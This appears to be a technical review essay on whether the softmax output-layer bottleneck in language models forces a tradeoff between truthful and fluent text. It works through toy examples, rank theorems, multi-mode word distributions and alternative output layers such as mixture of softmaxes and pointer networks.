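# Whether representational bottlenecks force language models to trade truthful outputs for fluent ones

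## How a language model turns internal states into words, and the claim to be tested

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. At each step, it condenses everything written so far into a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. From that list it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, commonly more than a hundred thousand candidates. This kind of narrowing is called a representational bottleneck. Some researchers blame it for a familiar fault of these models, which is that they write fluent statements that are false. They suspect that a model without room for all the information keeps what makes text sound right and loses what makes it true. Whether they are right depends on how the output step works, what "true" and "fluent" mean for a machine, and which bottleneck they mean.

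### From hidden state to probabilities

The pieces are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary. As a text passes through the model's layers, every position in it acquires a vector of *d* numbers, the hidden state, and *d* is the model's width. After the last layer comes the output layer, which papers also call the LM head or unembedding. It is a matrix with one row of *d* numbers per token. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state and the token's row entry by entry and adds up the products. The score is the token's logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates all the logits and divides each by their sum, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

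p(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

where h is the hidden state, w_v is the row for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Designers have tried many kinds of hidden layer, but as Godey and Artzi point out in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), the models all end in this same way, with one linear map and a softmax.

For example, in a toy model of width 2 with a vocabulary of four tokens, the text "The capital of Australia is" might produce the hidden state (2, 1).

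| Token | Row in output layer | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.66 |
| Sydney | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| Melbourne | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| banana | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next in some human text. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is 0.41 if the text went on with "Canberra" and 1.41 if it went on with "Sydney". Training then adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The formula doesn't depend on which city is correct, so if the text mistakenly has "Sydney", the adjustment raises the probability of "Sydney".

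Two other texts might lead to the hidden states (0, 3) and (1, −1), which give the logits (3, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, −1, −1). When the three rows of logits are stacked into a matrix, the last row is half the first minus half the second. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, each row that the remaining rows can produce by scaling and adding. Here the rank is 2, and it would still be 2 with a million texts. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states the general rule that the stacked logits of any collection of inputs have rank at most the width of the model.

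The toy model's low rank limits the predictions it can make, because Canberra's logit always equals Sydney's plus Melbourne's, whatever the hidden state. Suppose a text says that a coin toss will decide whether a team flies to Sydney or Melbourne, and stops just before the city's name. The right prediction is one half for each city. But if both cities have the logit t, Canberra has 2t and banana has −t, so unless t is zero, either Canberra or banana gets the highest probability. When Sydney and Melbourne are equally likely, the model can give each a probability of at most about 26%. Adding one entry to the hidden state would remove this limit. Softmax depends only on relative logits, a fact that *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses, so V tokens need a width of only V − 1.

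Real models are nowhere near that width.

| Model | Width | Vocabulary | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 31 |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,560 | 248,320 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 262,208 | 102 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | about 128,000 | 18 |

The first two rows come from *VASAE* (2026), the gpt-oss row from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Qwen and Gemma rows from Kadav and colleagues, and the last from the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The mismatch has persisted since GPT-2 appeared in 2019 because vocabularies have grown along with widths. A bigger model does not necessarily have a wider output. The two gpt-oss models have 21 and 117 billion parameters but the same width. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) lists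 a hidden size of 4,096 for GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, the same size as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists a hidden size of 5,120 for a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network.

Some recent designs also carry several vectors in parallel from layer to layer. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, has four streams of 2,560 numbers each. The width in the table is therefore not always the total number of values a network carries between layers.

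### Truthful, honest and fluent

An output is truthful if its claims are true, or if it reports uncertainty correctly. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes a narrow standard, which only requires a system to avoid stating falsehoods, from a broad one, which also requires it to be well calibrated and open about the limits of its knowledge. As the coin toss shows, the definition should include calibration when the question is about probabilities.

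An output is honest if it agrees with what the model internally represents as true, whether or not that is correct. Honesty is harder to determine because it may not be possible to ascribe beliefs to a system like GPT-3 at all, a question *Truthful AI* leaves open. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses the model's behaviour. It asks the model a question once neutrally and once under pressure to deceive, treats the neutral answer as the belief, and scores honesty by comparing the two answers. It scores accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts. Other researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from the hidden states. The two methods may disagree about what a model "believes".

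An output is fluent if it is likely under the distribution of human writing. Fluency in this sense depends on content as well as grammar, so a widespread misconception written in standard English is very fluent.

An output can have some of these properties and lack others. "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah", an example from the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), is fluent but false. "Of Saudi Arabia capital the Riyadh is" makes a true claim but is not fluent. The same survey mentions the belief that Thomas Edison alone created the light bulb, which models learn from simplified histories. If a model's hidden states represent that claim as true and the model asserts it, the output is honest but not truthful. A model would produce a true but dishonest output if its hidden states represented Sydney as the capital of Australia and it agreed with a user who had just said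 Canberra.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty. An honest model can still say something false if it lacks knowledge, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that sufficiently capable agents that know enough about their environment are truthful whenever they are honest. A representational bottleneck could in principle cause either kind of failure, by preventing a model from representing a fact or by keeping a fact it does represent out of its output.

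### The argument in four premises

In the literature the charge against the bottleneck is usually brief. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) gives it one paragraph in a list of causes of hallucination, the field's word for fluent output that is false or unfaithful to its source. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) is bolder and calls the output bottleneck a major reason for the factual errors of language models. Neither spells out a full argument for a trade of truth against fluency. Such an argument needs something like the following:

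1. A narrow output layer cannot express every probability distribution over the vocabulary.
2. Some of the distributions it cannot express are ones that truthful answers need.
3. Inside the model, truth competes with other features of text for the same limited dimensions.
4. Training settles that competition against truth.

Premise 1 follows mathematically if the probabilities of real language are varied enough, and the coin toss is a small example of it. Yang, Dai and colleagues proved the general theorem in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). They hypothesized that natural language is varied enough and supported this with examples. For instance, "korea" often follows "north" in an article on international politics, but hardly ever in a textbook on American domestic history.

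Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and premise 1 gives it little support. A model might misjudge the relative probabilities of two absurd continuations in every text it reads without any user ever noticing. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) cites a 2013 speech recogniser in which a low-rank output layer cut the number of parameters by 30 to 50% without raising the word error rate. Premise 2 requires a case where a correct answer depends on a distribution the model cannot produce. The 2023 hallucination survey suggests looking in contexts where several quite different words all deserve high probability.

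Premise 3 concerns the interior of the network rather than the output layer. The premise is that features, the properties of the text that the model represents, crowd one another. Features include the text's language, topic and tone. Truth appears to be a feature too, with its own direction in the space of hidden states.

Premise 4 concerns the training objective. According to the 2025 survey, maximum-likelihood training does not explicitly penalise factual errors, so a model might use its scarce dimensions for whatever best predicts text. This would harm truthfulness only if truth were a poor predictor of text, which it need not be. In the artificial language of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), true statements tend to occur next to other true statements, so a model can lower its loss by inferring whether the text so far is reliable.

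The first two premises can be true or false independently of the last two, and they don't by themselves imply a trade between truth and fluency. When the output layer cannot express a distribution, the model's prediction is wrong, which raises its loss on ordinary text as well. In the coin-toss example, the toy model writes "Canberra" too often, which is both untrue and unlikely, so truth and fluency suffer together. A trade also requires the unavoidable error to mostly reduce truthfulness, and that takes a claim about training much like premise 4.

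### Five places where room can run out

At least five different limits go by the name of bottleneck, or could.

- Output rank, the limit usually meant by "softmax bottleneck": the logits of all contexts together have rank at most *d*, so some distributions are out of reach.
- Gradient: during training the error signal has one entry per token, and the output layer compresses it to *d* numbers on the way back to the other layers.
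- Internal width: the hidden states between layers have limited room for truth alongside everything else the model represents.
- Readout: the hidden state contains the right answer, but the last step reads the wrong direction or applies the wrong threshold.
- Parameter memory: the weights can store only so many facts, and a fact they never stored is missing at any width.

The toy model can illustrate the gradient limit, which is perhaps the least familiar. If the next token was "Canberra", the error on the four logits is (−0.34, 0.24, 0.09, 0.004). Only (−0.10, −0.25) reaches the hidden state, and all the earlier layers have to learn from those two numbers. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) treats this and the output-rank limit as two effects of one layer, but they can do damage independently, because output rank restricts what any weights could express, while the gradient limit restricts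 what training finds.

Evidence about one of the five often doesn't apply to the others. For example, a narrow hidden layer normally has a non-linear step after it, so the representations that follow need not lie in a flat subspace. The output layer usually has no such step, which *Low-Rank Softmax* gives as the reason its constraint is so rigid. Likewise, if a probe can detect the truth of a fact from the final hidden state, that is evidence that the internal width was sufficient for that fact, but it does not test the readout.

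### What would make the tradeoff a forced one

A tradeoff between truth and fluency is forced only if no setting of the model's weights avoids it. For a model with a fixed width, vocabulary and number of parameters, we can set one target for how well it predicts human text and another for how often it answers truthfully. The architecture forces a tradeoff if each target is reachable on its own but no weights reach both. If some weights do reach both but training doesn't find them, then training produced the tradeoff, and different data, a different loss or later fine-tuning could remove it without adding dimensions.

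A fair test has two conditions. The model must say the same amount throughout because, as *Truthful AI* notes, a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful. The conflict between truth and fluency must also ease as the model gets wider, because copying people can conflict with telling the truth even without a bottleneck. If a third of all writers believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a perfect predictor of their writing would give "Sydney" a third of the probability at any width.

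A result from Godey and Artzi narrows down where the output layer could force a tradeoff. For any width of 2 or more and any vocabulary size, some weights give the most likely next token its correct probability to any desired precision. The toy model illustrates why, since multiplying its hidden state by ten, to (20, 10), raises the probability of "Canberra" above 0.9999. A tradeoff forced by limited output rank is therefore less likely in answers that depend on a single token than in answers that need several tokens in the right proportions. However, the result only shows that such weights exist. A narrow output layer might still make good weights so hard to find that training never reaches them. The width would then make outputs less truthful, but it would not force the tradeoff, because the same architecture allows a better solution.

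## Which word probabilities a narrow output layer cannot express

The toy model of width 2 could not divide its probability evenly between Sydney and Melbourne, and it was easy to see why because its output layer had only four rows. A hundred thousand rows are too many to inspect that way, so Yang and colleagues reasoned about the rank of the whole table of logits instead. Given one assumption about language, their theorem establishes premise 1 but not premise 2, which depends on where the errors occur and how large they are.

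### The softmax bottleneck theorem

Suppose a language has N contexts and M tokens. Let A be the table with one row per context and one column per token, in which each entry is the natural logarithm of the true probability that the token comes next. (Yang and colleagues assume that no true probability is exactly zero, so that the logarithms exist.) A model predicts every context correctly if softmax turns its logits into those probabilities. The logits don't have to equal the log-probabilities for this, because softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits of one context. So the model's logit matrix L has to be A plus some constant for each row:

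L = A + c·1ᵀ

where c is a column of N constants and 1ᵀ is a row of M ones. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row of ones. The added matrix therefore has rank 1 at most, and adding it to A lowers the rank by at most one. A model that gets everything right has logits of rank at least rank(A) − 1. But the logits are the stacked hidden states multiplied by the output layer, so their rank is at most d. If

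d < rank(A) − 1

no logit matrix meets both conditions, and the model must give at least one context the wrong distribution. The layers below the output play no part in the proof, so more depth or more training data cannot help.

Yang and colleagues assume that rank(A) is large for natural language. They could only argue for this, since nobody has access to a natural language's true distribution. If the rank were low, they point out, scaling and adding a few hundred basic patterns would generate every distribution, and linguistics has no natural candidates for such patterns.

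The assumption is probably safe, but partly because tiny changes to a matrix can raise its rank, which also makes the theorem less useful. Random noise in the ninth decimal place of a low-rank matrix almost certainly gives it full rank, so rank(A) could exceed d even if a model of width d matched the language to eight decimals. Taking logarithms also makes a drop from one in a billion to one in ten billion count as much as a drop from 0.9 to 0.09.

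A made-up language has 100,000 tokens and, for each token, one context in which that token has probability 0.9 and the others share the remaining 0.1 equally. Here A has full rank, and a model needs a width of 99,999 to match every context exactly. A far narrower model can still give the right token its 0.9 in every context and make errors only in how it divides the remaining 0.1. Premise 1 therefore holds in this language, but no reader would notice the errors.

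### King or woman

In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, Chang and McCallum (2022) found errors that a reader would notice. In one example, a jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first, and the text stops just before naming his choice. The next word should be "king" or "woman", with similar probabilities, but GPT-2 ranks "queen" second, although it is not one of the jester's options.

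The explanation lies in the rows of the output layer, which papers also call the tokens' embeddings. The embeddings of king, queen, man and woman tend to form a parallelogram, with king and woman at opposite corners:

king + woman = queen + man

Taking the product of each side with the hidden state gives the same equation for the four logits. Exponentiating both sides and dividing by the square of the softmax denominator turns it into an equation between probabilities:

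p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man)

If king and woman each have probability p, the probabilities of queen and man multiply to p², and two positive numbers with that product add up to at least 2p. The four probabilities then total at least 4p, so p is at most 1/4. When king and woman have different probabilities, the same reasoning shows that √p(king) + √p(woman) cannot exceed 1. A model that gave "king" 60% could give "woman" at most about 5%.

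| Desired prediction | king | woman | queen | man | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King only | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| King or queen | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | Yes |
| King or woman | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| All four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

So this geometry allows "king" alone to have a probability as close to 1 as one likes. It also allows an even split between neighbouring corners, but not between opposite ones.

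Real embeddings satisfy the parallelogram equation only roughly. In the GPT-2 prediction that Chang and McCallum show, king has probability 0.70, queen 0.15, woman 0.05 and man 0.02. The product for king and woman is 0.035 and the product for queen and man is 0.003, so the products differ by a factor of about 12. If king + woman = queen + man + ε, where ε is a small leftover vector, this factor is exp(h·ε), where h is the hidden state. Its maximum depends on the lengths of h and ε. Chang and McCallum work through a case where h is at most 20 long and ε is at most 0.01 long. The factor is then at most 1.22, so if king and woman are equally likely, they can get at most about 26% each instead of 25%. Giving king and woman 45% each and the other two words 5% each would require a factor of 81. With h at most 20 long, ε would have to be at least 0.22 long.

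If the four embeddings have no exact or near dependence, the obstacle disappears, because a hidden state can then give the four words any logits. A parallelogram lies in a plane, so one extra dimension is enough to move a corner out of it, and GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. In a model of width 4,096, limited width guarantees a dependence only among sets of 4,097 or more embeddings, so a dependence among four comes from training rather than from the architecture. Chang and McCallum explain that a context that favours "queen" over "king" usually favours "woman" over "man" to a similar degree, so training separates the words in each pair along the same direction.

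Wider models have room to avoid this, but they don't reliably do so. Chang and McCallum measured how close sets of word embeddings come to linear dependence in three GPT models, from GPT-2 small to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and in two T5 models. In every model, related words came closer to dependence than random words did. GPT-J did better than GPT-2 small on analogies like king and queen but worse on words that are merely similar, and the larger T5 did worse than the smaller one.

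They also tested whether fine-tuning could overcome the problem in GPT-2 small. With the embeddings frozen, they trained it on 122,000 template sentences that mention two words from an analogy and could continue with either, then tested it on new word pairs. For a sentence about someone who has been to Paris and Germany and loves one of the two more, the fine-tuned model gave Paris a probability of 0.893, France 0.045 and Germany 0.033. A version with an output layer that combines several softmaxes gave Paris 0.544 and Germany 0.389, which suggests that the single hidden state caused most of the error. On validation sentences, the standard model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better) was 2.30 for words at opposite corners and 2.11 for neighbours, the order that the geometry predicts.

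In ordinary text, the effect is real but modest. The combined output layer produced clearly multi-peaked predictions in about 10% of contexts from web text and 6% from Wikipedia. On those Wikipedia contexts, it lowered the loss by 0.10, compared with 0.02 elsewhere. The 0.10 difference means the standard layer gave the actual next token about 10% less probability than the combined layer did.

Chang and McCallum suggest that this limit could cause some hallucinations and biases. If 60% of the characters in the training text were male and 40% female, the model might have to make its characters male more than 60% of the time. As in the coin-toss example, its output would be both less truthful and less fluent.

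Questions of fact mostly escape the problem. For a question with two possible answers, the log of the odds is

log [p(yes) / p(no)] = h · (w_yes − w_no)

and as long as the two embeddings differ, some hidden state gives this any value at all. Other tokens may still take a share of the probability, as "Canberra" did in the coin-toss example, but the output layer never prevents a model from preferring "no" to "yes", or from weighing them equally. Neither does a model need an even split in order to be truthful about uncertainty. It can write that the team will fly to either Sydney or Melbourne with equal chances, and since both orders of the names are correct, each token in that sentence can have a probability close to 1 when its turn comes.

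### How many likely tokens fit

Godey and Artzi prove that a width of 2 is enough for a single leading token. They place the rows of the output layer at different points on a circle of radius 1 and, in each context, point the hidden state at the row of the token that should lead. If the hidden state has length α, the leading token's logit is α. Every other token's logit is α times the cosine of the angle between its row and the leader's, so it is smaller whenever α is above 0. At α = 0, all V tokens have probability 1/V. As α grows, the leader's probability rises continuously toward 1, so it can take any value between 1/V and 1.

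This construction is impractical for a real model. With 100,000 evenly spaced tokens, the leading token's logit exceeds its neighbours' by only two billionths of α, so giving it a probability of 99% requires a hidden state about 2.7 billion units long. The proof also covers only the leading token. If "Canberra" should have 60%, the other 40% goes mainly to whichever tokens happen to be next to it on the circle.

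In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) derive bounds showing that even an output layer filled with random numbers can give accurate probabilities to a model's m most likely tokens, for "rather large values of m", when the rest don't matter. Their tests on random and trained matrices support this. They also derive a ceiling on how many probabilities any trained output layer can specify. Some ceiling has to exist because d numbers can fix at most d ratios, and therefore at most d + 1 probabilities, independently. Basri and Jacobs conclude that it is an open question whether the softmax bottleneck limits large language models significantly.

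*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) gives the minimum width at which, for every possible group of k tokens, some hidden state splits the probability evenly among those k and leaves almost nothing for the rest. If the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens, the minimum width is exactly 2k.

The proof generalises the king-and-woman example. The tokens with the highest logits are those whose embeddings lie furthest out in the direction of the hidden state. For an even split, the k chosen embeddings must be level with one another and further out than all the others. King and woman fail because the line between them crosses the line between queen and man, so neither pair can be further out than the other. Radon's theorem extends this to higher dimensions: any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap.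 The smaller group has at most d/2 + 1 members, so there is always some group of that size or smaller whose tokens cannot all have higher logits than the rest.

Zucchet and colleagues use an old construction with polynomials to show that 2k dimensions are enough. For k = 2, the width is 4 and token number t has the row (t, t², t³, t⁴). Its logit is then a polynomial in t, with the four entries of the hidden state as coefficients. The polynomial −(t − 2)²(t − 4)² splits the probability between tokens 2 and 4. It is zero at those two tokens and negative elsewhere, with values of −9 at token 1, −1 at token 3 and −9 at token 5. The hidden state can omit the constant term, which does not affect the softmax. Multiplying the hidden state by ten turns the −1 into −10 and leaves tokens 2 and 4 with 49.999% each. Each additional token in the group requires another squared factor, which adds two dimensions.

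By this measure, real models have more than enough width. Four equally good answers need a width of 8. GPT-2 small, with a width of 768, could in principle split its probability evenly among any 384 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B among any 2,048.

These figures assume that the rest of the network produces exactly the right hidden state. Zucchet and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates small errors in the hidden state, in which the width has to grow in proportion to k·log(V/k). For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256, a proportionality constant of 1 would allow groups of about 800 tokens, and a constant of 10 would allow groups of about 50. Either size would cover most questions with several right answers.

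The results look contradictory only if one overlooks how much each asks the model to get right.

| Required in every context | Width |
|---|---|
| The exact probability of all M tokens | at least rank(A) − 1, which can be as much as M − 1 |
| The right probability for the leading token | 2 is enough |
| An even split among any k tokens | 2k, with perfect hidden states |
| An even split among any k tokens, nearly | of order k·log(V/k), with imperfect hidden states |

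The theorem of Yang and colleagues belongs in the first row, and most of the accuracy it requires concerns tokens that almost never occur. The other rows concern likely tokens, for which widths in the thousands are more than enough. The failures that Chang and McCallum report in GPT-2 don't contradict this, because the bounds show that good weights exist, not that training will find them.

Training can find weights that split probability evenly over a set of tokens, at least when that is the network's only task. The LessWrong post *neural networks learn bloom filters* describes a network trained to do this for randomly drawn sets. The network put nearly all the probability on the right tokens, except in a rare and distinct cluster of failures.

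In a harder test, on language modelling, Zucchet and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and four million parameters, on text generated from known probabilities for each word given the two before it. Among word pairs that occurred equally often, the model's predictions were worse for those with more plausible continuations. It consistently gave some probability to words that never follow the pair. Widening the hidden state improved predictions for contexts with many plausible continuations and barely changed them for contexts with one. This is what one would expect if limited width interferes with dividing probability among several words but not with predicting a single word.

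Zucchet and colleagues found a similar trend in a larger model by comparing OLMo-2 1B with OLMo-2 13B, using the 13B model's predictions in place of the true distribution. The two models' predictions differed more in more ambiguous contexts, except for some rare contexts in which both could copy from earlier text. This comparison is weaker evidence about width because the 13B model is itself far from the true distribution, as they acknowledge, and the two models differ in much more than width. In their theory, ambiguity also takes up more parameters, slows learning and makes the training signal noisier, and even a very wide output layer would not remove these effects.

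### Tokens that can never come first

An output layer could block a single correct answer if that answer's token can never rank first. Suppose the toy model has a fifth token, "Perth", with the row (0.5, 0.5), halfway between Sydney's (1, 0) and Melbourne's (0, 1). Its logit is always the average of theirs. An average cannot exceed the larger of two numbers, so "Perth" never ranks first alone, even when the text so far is "The capital of Western Australia is". A model that always writes its most likely token could not give the right answer, however well its other layers represented it.

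The same holds for any token whose embedding lies inside the convex hull of the other embeddings, the solid they span. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) shows that the words on the hull's surface limit the probability of the words inside it. Godey and Artzi's circle avoids this problem by putting every token on the edge, but training could in principle leave some inside.

A narrow output layer rarely prevents a token from ever being the most probable one. *Low-Rank Softmax* calls such tokens unargmaxable and searched for them in 7 language models and 143 translation models. Only 13 of the translation models had any, and the affected tokens were all noisy and infrequent. Unargmaxable tokens are rare because, in hundreds of dimensions, a token's vector seldom falls inside the convex hull of the others unless it lies unusually close to the centre. The search dates from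 2022 and included few language models, so it does not rule out exceptions in newer ones. But it gives little reason to think that models are unable to rank the names, dates and numbers in factual answers first.

These results should temper the common summary that the bottleneck partly limits expressivity in practice. *Copy-Paste Language Models* cites four papers for this claim, but one of them, *Low-Rank Softmax*, found that unargmaxable tokens are no concern for most practitioners, and in another, Basri and Jacobs question whether the limit matters much.

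### Errors among unlikely tokens

Most of the error that the theorem guarantees can therefore fall on unlikely tokens, where the error for each token is small but can still do harm. Suppose each of 100,000 unsuitable tokens has a probability of one in ten million, for a combined probability of 1%. A model that samples its output at random would then write at least one of them in 99% of 500-token texts, and the rest of the text would have to continue from that mistake.

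The usual remedy is truncation, which discards every token whose probability is below some threshold before sampling. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains why it works. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ. Then the tokens that can come next receive at least exp(−δ) of the total probability, which leaves at most 1 − exp(−δ) for the impossible ones. Any token with a probability above 1 − exp(−δ), which is about 0.095 for δ = 0.1, must therefore be a possible continuation.

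A threshold fails when an unsuitable token outranks a suitable one, as in the toy model's coin toss. The hidden state with the lowest loss gives Sydney 35%, Canberra 30%, Melbourne 20% and banana 15%. Any threshold that keeps Melbourne, a correct continuation, also keeps Canberra, which is incorrect.

The same paper shows that the output layer contains information about these errors. When the loss is at its minimum, the average of the layer's rows is the same whether they are weighted by the model's probabilities or by the true ones. In the example, both averages are (0.5, 0.5). Someone who knew only the output layer and the model's prediction could therefore work out every true distribution that fits. All of them give Sydney at least 25%, so Sydney is certainly a possible continuation. Canberra, Melbourne and banana could each have a true probability of zero, and the model's ranking of the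 three doesn't show which of them are possible. In a real model, this kind of check can keep a good token that a threshold would discard, while still excluding a worse token that the model ranks higher. It works only for errors caused by the bottleneck, not for those a model may make because it has learned too little.

Errors of this kind support premise 2 less than they seem to. A stray "banana" is both false and bad prose, and truncation removes most such tokens whether or not they would have made a statement false. The errors would favour fluency over truth only if they gave extra probability to words that are wrong but sound right. Near-dependence among related words, like the one that promotes France over Germany, could do that, but the theorem does not imply that this happens in general.

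### Low rank in real models' logits

One could object to premise 1 that language may not need a high rank after all, because models that write it well have logits of low rank. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) contains the most striking evidence of this sort. It considers a table whose rows are possible beginnings of a text and whose columns are possible continuations, each many tokens long. Each entry is the log-probability that the model gives the continuation after that beginning. The output layer doesn't force this table to have a low rank, since the model computes a new hidden state after every token of the continuation. Yet a low-rank table turned out to approximate it well in a range of modern models. The probability of a continuation f after a beginning h behaves roughly as though it were proportional to

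exp(φ(h) · ψ(f))

with one short vector φ(h) for each beginning and another, ψ(f), for each continuation.

This finding applies to models, not to the language they learned from. For single tokens, this is because an output layer of width d produces logits of rank at most d whatever text the model trains on, including text in the made-up language that needs a rank of 99,999. Yang and colleagues measured the ranks of two kinds of model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A standard model of width 400 had logits of rank 400, while a model that mixed several softmaxes produced log-probabilities of rank 9,981 from the same text.

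The higher figure is not a measurement of English either. A mixture takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which alone can produce a high rank from almost any data. The mixture did predict the text better, but it is disputed whether its rank was the reason. Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen took up this question in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*.

The inference fails in a less obvious way for longer continuations. If a model never learned some distinction, its logits don't reflect it, so its table can have a lower rank than the language's. A low-rank approximation can also be good overall and still get facts wrong. The year an obscure treaty was signed affects only a handful of entries in an enormous table, and getting all of them wrong can barely raise the average error.

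Measuring the rank of the language itself requires the true word probabilities, and estimating those requires many examples of what people write after the same long passage. Text rarely provides these examples. In the web documents that Godey and Artzi examined, nearly every context occurred only once.

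## What changing the output layer does to factual accuracy

If a narrow output layer causes false statements, replacing it with one that can express more distributions should make false statements less common, provided nothing else changes. Researchers have built such replacements since 2017, mostly to predict ordinary text better. A few also checked whether their models' summaries agreed with the source, or whether the models answered science questions correctly.

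### Raising the rank

Yang and colleagues proposed the mixture of softmaxes along with their theorem. The model derives several hidden states from its last one, turns each into a full set of probabilities, and averages the results:

p(v) = Σ_k π_k · softmax(W·h_k)_v

Here W is the output layer and h_k is the k-th hidden state. The weights π_k depend on the text so far and add up to one.

With this layer, the toy model can handle the coin toss. The hidden state (10, −10) gives Sydney almost all the probability, (−10, 20) gives Melbourne almost all of it, and an equal mixture gives Sydney and Melbourne 50% each. This works only if the model averages the probabilities. Averaging the two hidden states would give (0, 5), which puts Canberra and Melbourne at 49.7% each and Sydney at 0.3%. Yang and colleagues used as a baseline a model that averages hidden states, since it has the same extra parts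 but keeps the rank limit.

On the Penn Treebank, the mixture of softmaxes lowered the perplexity of a leading recurrent model from 57.3 to 54.4, with slightly fewer parameters. It needs more computation, however, because the model calculates several softmaxes over the whole vocabulary for every token.

Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, avoided the extra softmaxes by changing the formula:

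p(v) = exp(z_v)·σ(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)·σ(z_u)

where z_v is the logit of token v and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This amounts to replacing each logit z with 2z − log(1 + exp(z)) before an ordinary softmax. The graph of that function bends near zero, from a slope of 2 to a slope of 1, and bending every entry of a low-rank table can raise its rank. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, let the model learn the shape of the curve, as long as it always rises. They prove that this condition costs nothing in rank: if any function applied entry by entry can raise a table's rank to some level, an increasing function can too.

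But an increasing function never changes the order of the tokens, so in the coin toss either Canberra or banana is still at least as likely as the right answers. Like softmax, sigsoftmax can give each city about 26%, and no increasing function can give both cities more than a third. The theorem does not apply to these output layers, but they still fail the coin toss. Both teams report better predictions than with softmax, but the improvement cannot come from rankings that softmax could not express. A higher rank is therefore weak evidence that a model can put the right words first.

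### Copying words from the text

A pointer network scores a word that already occurs in the text by comparing the current hidden state with the hidden states at the word's earlier occurrences, so the vector for "king" depends on the story. The vectors for "king" and "woman" can be close together in a tale about a jester, even though their rows in the output layer are far apart. Pointer networks were popular additions to recurrent models, but designers mostly dropped them when transformers arrived, because a transformer's attention layers can already look back at earlier words.

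Chang, McCallum and three colleagues revived pointer networks in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*. They suspected that pointers help by getting around the softmax bottleneck, and that looking at earlier hidden states contributes little. To test this, they designed a simpler layer, the context partition. It keeps the ordinary rows of the output layer but uses one version of the hidden state to score words that occur in the text and another to score all other words. In the coin toss, the toy model could use the hidden state (10, 10) to score Sydney and Melbourne and (0, 0) to score the other two tokens. The logits would then be 10, 10, 0 and 0, giving Sydney and Melbourne almost exactly half the probability each.

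A context partition cannot help when the candidate words do not appear in the text. After "My favorite actor is Ryan", for example, the next word could be "Reynolds" or "Gosling". To handle such cases, the team added a reranker partition, which takes the words with the highest ordinary logits and scores them again with a separate hidden state. Their combined layer for GPT-2 has a context partition, a pointer and two reranker partitions, one for the top 20 words and one for the top 100.

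Two GPT-2 models were trained further with each output layer, and their perplexity was measured on Wikipedia. All rows below except the first also use an enlarged input, which gives the output layer information from three recent positions and three layers.

| Output layer | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 24.28 | 20.12 |
| Softmax with enlarged input | 24.08 | 20.07 |
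| Mixture of softmaxes | 23.82 | 19.86 |
| Pointer network (Pointer Sentinel) | 23.53 | 19.87 |
| Context partition | 23.56 | 19.83 |
| Combined layer | 23.42 | 19.71 |

The context partition did as well as the pointer network without using earlier hidden states to represent the words, which supports the team's suspicion. A test on Chang and McCallum's template sentences from 2022 also supports it. With the standard layer and enlarged input, perplexity was 2.27 for words at opposite corners and 2.13 for neighbours. With the combined layer, it was 1.69 for both. The combined layer removed the difference that the geometry predicts, so it fixes the problem it targets.

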